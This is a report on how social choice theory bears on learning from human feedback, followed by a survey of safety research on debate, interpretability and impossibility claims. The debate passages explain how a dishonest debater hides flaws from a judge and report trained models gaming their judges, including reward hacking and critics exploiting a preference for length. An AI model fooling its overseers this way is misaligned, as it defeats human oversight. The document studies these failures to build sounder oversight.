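Even if a system understood each person perfectly, people would still disagree. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a circle instead of a ranking.

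The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this problem is general. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these requirements:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, whatever they think of C. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
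- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied the theorem to training from human feedback. A democratic process that meets the first two requirements would have to give all authority to one rater. The paper also applied Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule respecting unanimous preferences can guarantee at most one person's individual rights.

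Arrow's theorem doesn't transfer directly to preference learning. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists differences between voting and preference modelling that may affect what the classic results mean. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites Arrow in support of its proposal but acknowledges that he considered rankings of separate options, whereas training fits continuous scores to probabilities.

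The standard method of learning what people want is very close to a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often they win against a randomly chosen rival. This is because training adjusts each score until the answer's predicted average win rate matches its real one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate. Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century election method.

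The Borda count does not satisfy independence. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B, and the developer then adds C, a clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B overtakes A although no rater has changed their mind about the two. This case is realistic because language models produce paraphrases all the time.

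In practice, training can even violate the unanimity requirement, because a reward model can't score every answer separately. Suppose a model can use only length, and its scores must steadily rise or steadily fall as answers get longer. If every rater prefers 200 words to 100, and either to 1,000, the best fit is a score that falls with length. The model then ranks 100 words above 200, even though every rater prefers 200. Real reward models are much more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that the failure can also occur in richer model classes.

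### Answers from 2024 to 2026

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) treat Arrow's theorem as a starting point in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Voting theorists have spent decades studying what becomes possible under weaker versions of his requirements, and AI researchers could use the results.

Full independence is impossible, but a weaker version requires only that adding a near-copy of an answer should hardly change the scores. A version of Bradley–Terry training achieves this by giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, though someone has to decide which answers count as close. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) cite Arrow and design training formulas that imitate other voting rules, such as Kemeny's, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons.

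Nash learning trains the model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, rather than to follow a single ranking. For the three raters whose votes form a circle, the model would give A, B and C a third of the time each. Let η measure how closely raters' choices follow the strength of their preferences. In the worst case, when η is large, the best achievable average satisfaction is at least about η times what standard training delivers, but only about η/2 times what Nash learning delivers. No method that gets one comparison from each rater can improve on Nash learning's worst-case guarantee.

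Asking each rater for more than one comparison would also help. If raters split evenly between formal and chatty answers, they may all be indifferent or may form two camps with strong views. One choice per person isn't enough to tell these cases apart. If each person chooses twice, those with strong views nearly always repeat their choice, while the indifferent ones do so only half the time. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

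If each user gets a model fitted to their own preferences, nobody has to combine different users' preferences, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies. This personalisation works well for tone and length, but less well for requests that affect other people, such as help with a cruel message. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Training one model per group is a compromise, but each group still has to settle its own disagreements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that pluralistic methods do not by themselves solve the problems of aggregation.

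Raters might also lie if they knew the rule. Someone who mildly prefers formal answers could exaggerate to pull the average their way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that make lying pointless. Its main example picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences, which is an odd remedy because it makes the chosen rater a dictator in Arrow's sense.

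### What developers do about disagreement

Few of these ideas seem to have reached deployed systems. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments replace the raters' split with the majority's choice before training. The replacement is meant to remove noise, but it also changes the voting rule. In the example with the paraphrase, A wins both of its contests and returns to the top. The replacement also discards the dissenting votes, so a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote in the data.

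Other developers try to get raters to agree in the first place. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that helping raters with language models and retrieved examples raised the agreement rate on objective tasks from 81 to 93 per cent. Raising agreement makes sense when one answer is correct, but it makes less sense when people disagree because they value different things. Outsiders can rarely check which raters a company used, because developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites.

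The clearest change in deployed practice is that companies now write down how their models should behave and ask the public about it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its rules, the Model Spec, and changed some of the rules where they did not. OpenAI has also published scoring guides written by members of the public, and warns that different ways of combining them give different scores. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes earlier projects it funded, which found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a process for using public input in training itself.

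Arrow's theorem applies to voting rules, so it doesn't constrain a company that consults people and then uses its own judgement. The company still decides which disagreements lead to a change. OpenAI says it consults people because no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, and that reason doesn't depend on a theorem.

Arrow's theorem has had a visible effect on research, where several of the new methods cite it as their motivation, but the work is still young. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between voting theory and training as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

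## Safety research: checking models, and claims that alignment is impossible

Raters who miss a persuasive mistake in a long legal memo might catch it if somebody pointed it out. Researchers hope that other AI systems can point out such mistakes, so that people can supervise work they could not check alone, a goal called scalable oversight. Another approach is to look inside a model and work out how it reaches its answers. Researchers have found negative results for both approaches, and a few papers claim to prove that nobody can make capable AI safe.

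### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, such as a person. Suppose one system has written a large program and the other says it contains a bug. The critic names a function, the author traces through it, the critic disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

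This could save a lot of work. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument has a million basic steps, but the judge checks only one. When the main claim is false, at least one of its ten supports is false, and an honest critic picks a false one at every level. Irving and colleagues proved that this method would let a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows which support is false.

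In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses a huge number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. At least one of these is false, but a critic who could always identify a false one could also factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The critic can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

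Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, but they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for that claim, then repeat the process. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

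### Rejecting fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) made the critic's job easier. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, its reward is proportional to the estimator's error.

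Suppose that one of ten supports is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each support a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding flaws.

The estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, all of which must hold. The estimator can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being right while claiming that exactly one is wrong, which would make the proof fail. The prover knows that every step is right, but can expose an error of only one percentage point in the estimate for each step.

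The protocol therefore needs a new premise, stability, which means that if each support is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. In the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. It is only 4 for the claim that most studies find a drug effective, if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The protocol suits conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence, but not most mathematical proofs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving to proof-checking software.

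An unstable argument loses whether it is right or wrong, so if this premise fails, the protocol becomes less useful but not less safe. This is a careful response to the negative result because it identifies what makes obfuscation possible and requires that it be absent. However, the judge must reject some correct answers that both systems know, because nobody can give a stable argument for them.

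Several gaps remain. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim, and the guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. The estimator's computing budget includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q supports, which is about 4,000 for four supports and over a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody can run because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The main theorem was also wrong at first because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected.

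The same three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol that works on every question, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover states which supports are true and loses if the critic shows that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise the critic picks a support at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the prover lies about the drug, it must misdescribe at least a quarter of the studies it lists as favourable, so a random pick finds a misdescribed study at least a quarter of the time. With 99 supports at each of five levels, the full argument has about 9.5 billion basic claims, but the critic catches a lie in at least one debate in 1,024 (4⁵) on average.

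Li and colleagues also proved a new limit. A protocol that uses only human verdicts, and nothing about how people reach them, needs on the order of ρ^d verdicts for an argument with d levels. Their own protocol already matches this limit. Handling more fragile arguments would therefore require a protocol that uses information about how people reach their verdicts, and it is hard to see how to build one.

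### Debate in training

Published experiments mostly test much simpler debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 model on mathematics questions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent.

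The improvement depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

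In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training them. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs and made no difference for two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement.

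These results are encouraging for a single critique, but they hardly test the theory, which relies on many levels of argument. Mathematics is also an odd test for protocols that reject fragile arguments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the broader objection that theories of oversight should focus on learning. A protocol may be able to certify a correct answer even if training never produces a model that gives it.

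### Too many explanations

A judge who can't follow a model's arguments could examine its workings instead. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour as a simple algorithm that particular neurons carry out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which a simple perceptron cannot do. Several algorithms can do this task. One checks that at least one input is on but not both, and another checks whether the first input is on and the second off, or the second on and the first off.

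The network was small enough to search exhaustively. One common approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons as logical steps. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The other approach is to start with an algorithm, find neurons that match its intermediate steps, and check that altering those neurons has the effect the algorithm predicts. The team tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

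In further tests, Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the other approach. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can do a full count for a language model, so the problem might be milder there, but Méloux's team reasonably asks anyone who thinks so to show why.

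No number of unlabelled pictures can show which hidden factors produced them, because different factors can produce the same pictures. Researchers who study a network can read every number in it, but they have no agreed standard for what counts as the right explanation of how it works. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They even obtained perfect matches for language models with random parameters, which could not do the task. A complicated enough mapping can do the computation itself, so the match reveals nothing about the network. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids the theorem, but then they need a reason to think that networks store information linearly.

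Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also discuss relaxing the standard and accepting several explanations, as long as they help people predict or control the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar direction in late 2025, when it announced that it had moved away from fully reverse-engineering networks and would measure progress on concrete tasks.

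Judging explanations by their usefulness works well when someone can check the result. If an explanation suggests that switching off a neuron will stop a model from inventing citations, a developer can switch it off and count the invented citations. This approach works less well for situations that nobody can test in advance, such as a model being sure that nobody is watching. Two explanations that pass every test may lead to different predictions about those situations, just as two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

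### Five kinds of impossibility

Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy classify a much wider range of theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI*, including several covered earlier in this report.

| Kind | Source of the difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No formal method settles every question of some type | Rice's theorem on programs |
| Indistinguishability | Different truths produce the same data | Hidden factors behind pictures |
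| Induction | Limited experience fits many theories | No free lunch |
| Trade-offs | Several goals cannot all be fully met | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | The answer would take too much time or memory | Building machine ethics from the bottom up |

Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that safety research should start from the limits of AI and work inwards to current technology, instead of trying to catch up with each new system. They consider this the "most prudent approach" to long-term safety. Impossibility theorems can direct research even when nobody knows what a solution would look like.

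Knowing the limits early is useful, but in their own list, the results that sound most relevant to advanced AI often have the weakest support. The list marks the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and notes that it applies under "degenerate conditions". It marks the claim that AI is unexplainable as unproved. Arrow's theorem and Rice's theorem are proved, but showing that either one limits a particular system takes a further argument.

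Rice's theorem is easy to misapply. Under the theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have the property or none do). Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that theorems of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. The theorems do rule out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and do something harmful if it finds one. To judge this program, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

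But an engineer doesn't need to judge every program. Suppose the last step of a heating controller replaces any setting above 25 degrees with 25. It is then easy to prove that the controller's output never exceeds 25 degrees, however complicated the earlier steps are. As in the example of the depots, a method that fails on some cases may still work on the one you have. A checker can also reject every program it can't prove safe, which means it rejects some safe programs but accepts no unsafe ones.

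Large neural networks are still very hard to check, but for other reasons. A network that reads at most 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of the full length alone, which is far too many to try. There is also no formal definition of "harmless" to check the outputs against.

### "The Alignment Trap", premise by premise

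Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that making AI safe through machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for complex behaviour. Yao says that teaching a system to be safe requires examples covering every rule, and that nobody can produce those examples without a complete list of the rules. But people can often provide examples without knowing the rules. Hardly anyone can state the rules for recognising a cat, yet people easily label photographs of cats, and networks trained on those labels recognise new cats. The argument doesn't settle the serious question of whether networks generalise well enough to be safe.

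Yao next assumes that people tolerate less risk as systems become more capable, so the permitted error rate approaches zero. That would be true if capability and potential damage grew without limit, but any real system has a finite capability and a permitted error rate above zero. Yao puts the maximum rate for high-impact systems at one error in a billion, which is a claim about what society will demand. Five further claims are meant to show that nobody can meet this requirement.

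| Claim | What Yao proves | What Yao assumes or asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe networks fill no volume among all networks | Nothing, because the proof fails | Safe networks form an extremely thin set |
| Nobody can check safety in a reasonable time | Checking is hard in the worst case, for very small error rates | Real systems are like the worst case |
| Nobody can get the training data | Seeing a one-in-a-million event takes about a million random samples | Systems must learn from real disasters |
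| Safety rules do not fit in a network | Nothing | The rules are too many and too irregular to compress |
| Training for capability reduces safety | Nothing | The two goals generally pull in opposite directions |

The claim about volume would mean that a randomly chosen network is never safe. Yao calls a network safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and says that the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3. Small enough changes to its parameters keep the margin above 0.1, so all the networks close to it are also safe, and together they fill a nonzero volume. Yao's proof is mistaken because it relies on an arbitrarily small change always being able to make the network unsafe. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met a looser safety standard.

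A related theorem concludes that training will almost never reach a safe network, but it assumes as an axiom that the set of safe networks is thin. It also treats training as a typical path through the space of networks, when training is a directed search. A directed search can reach a set with no volume, as when a ball rolling into a bowl settles at the single lowest point from almost any start.

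The result about checking is much better. A flexible enough network can represent any logical formula with m variables and misbehave on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. To confirm that the network never misbehaves, you have to confirm that the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for every formula. But developers can choose networks that are easier to check. The proof also applies only when the permitted error rate is below 2^(−m), which is slightly less than one in a billion for m = 30 and shrinks as m grows. Yao's own limit is therefore too high for the theorem to apply to the large systems that the paper is about. Three billion random trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that a system meets that limit.

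Yao replies that random trials prove little if a capable system searches for ways around its constraints. This is a strong reason to care about the worst case, but it doesn't show that every system's worst case is bad.

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims that every useful network must fail catastrophically. A universal approximator is a type of network that can imitate any continuous function if it is large enough. Some networks of this type certainly behave terribly, but it doesn't follow that the one a developer trains will. Yao also counts as a "catastrophe" any point where the output changes abruptly, but such changes can be harmless, as when a thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees. Yao uses this argument to dismiss debate, interpretability and AI-assisted safety research in a line each.

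### Limits as design advice

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) draws more practical conclusions. It treats alignment as a problem in which several agents, including people, must approximately agree on a number of objectives. Nayebi proves that the communication this requires becomes unmanageable when there are too many agents or objectives, however clever the agents are. He advises developers to agree on a smaller set of objectives rather than give up on alignment. He also advises them to concentrate oversight where safety matters most, since limited samples will miss rare but dangerous situations. The advice is sensible, though many people would have given it without the theorem.

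It is unclear whether any of these results have changed how developers justify releasing a model. Google DeepMind researchers helped design both of the new debate protocols, and the company has trained models with a critic. But Kenton and colleagues present their experiment as evidence that debate is feasible, not as a description of how Google trains its products. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Elasky and colleagues explain that this argument holds only if debate provides trustworthy rewards and if further assumptions about training and obfuscated arguments are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose protocol addresses one of those assumptions, say that the sketch still has many gaps.
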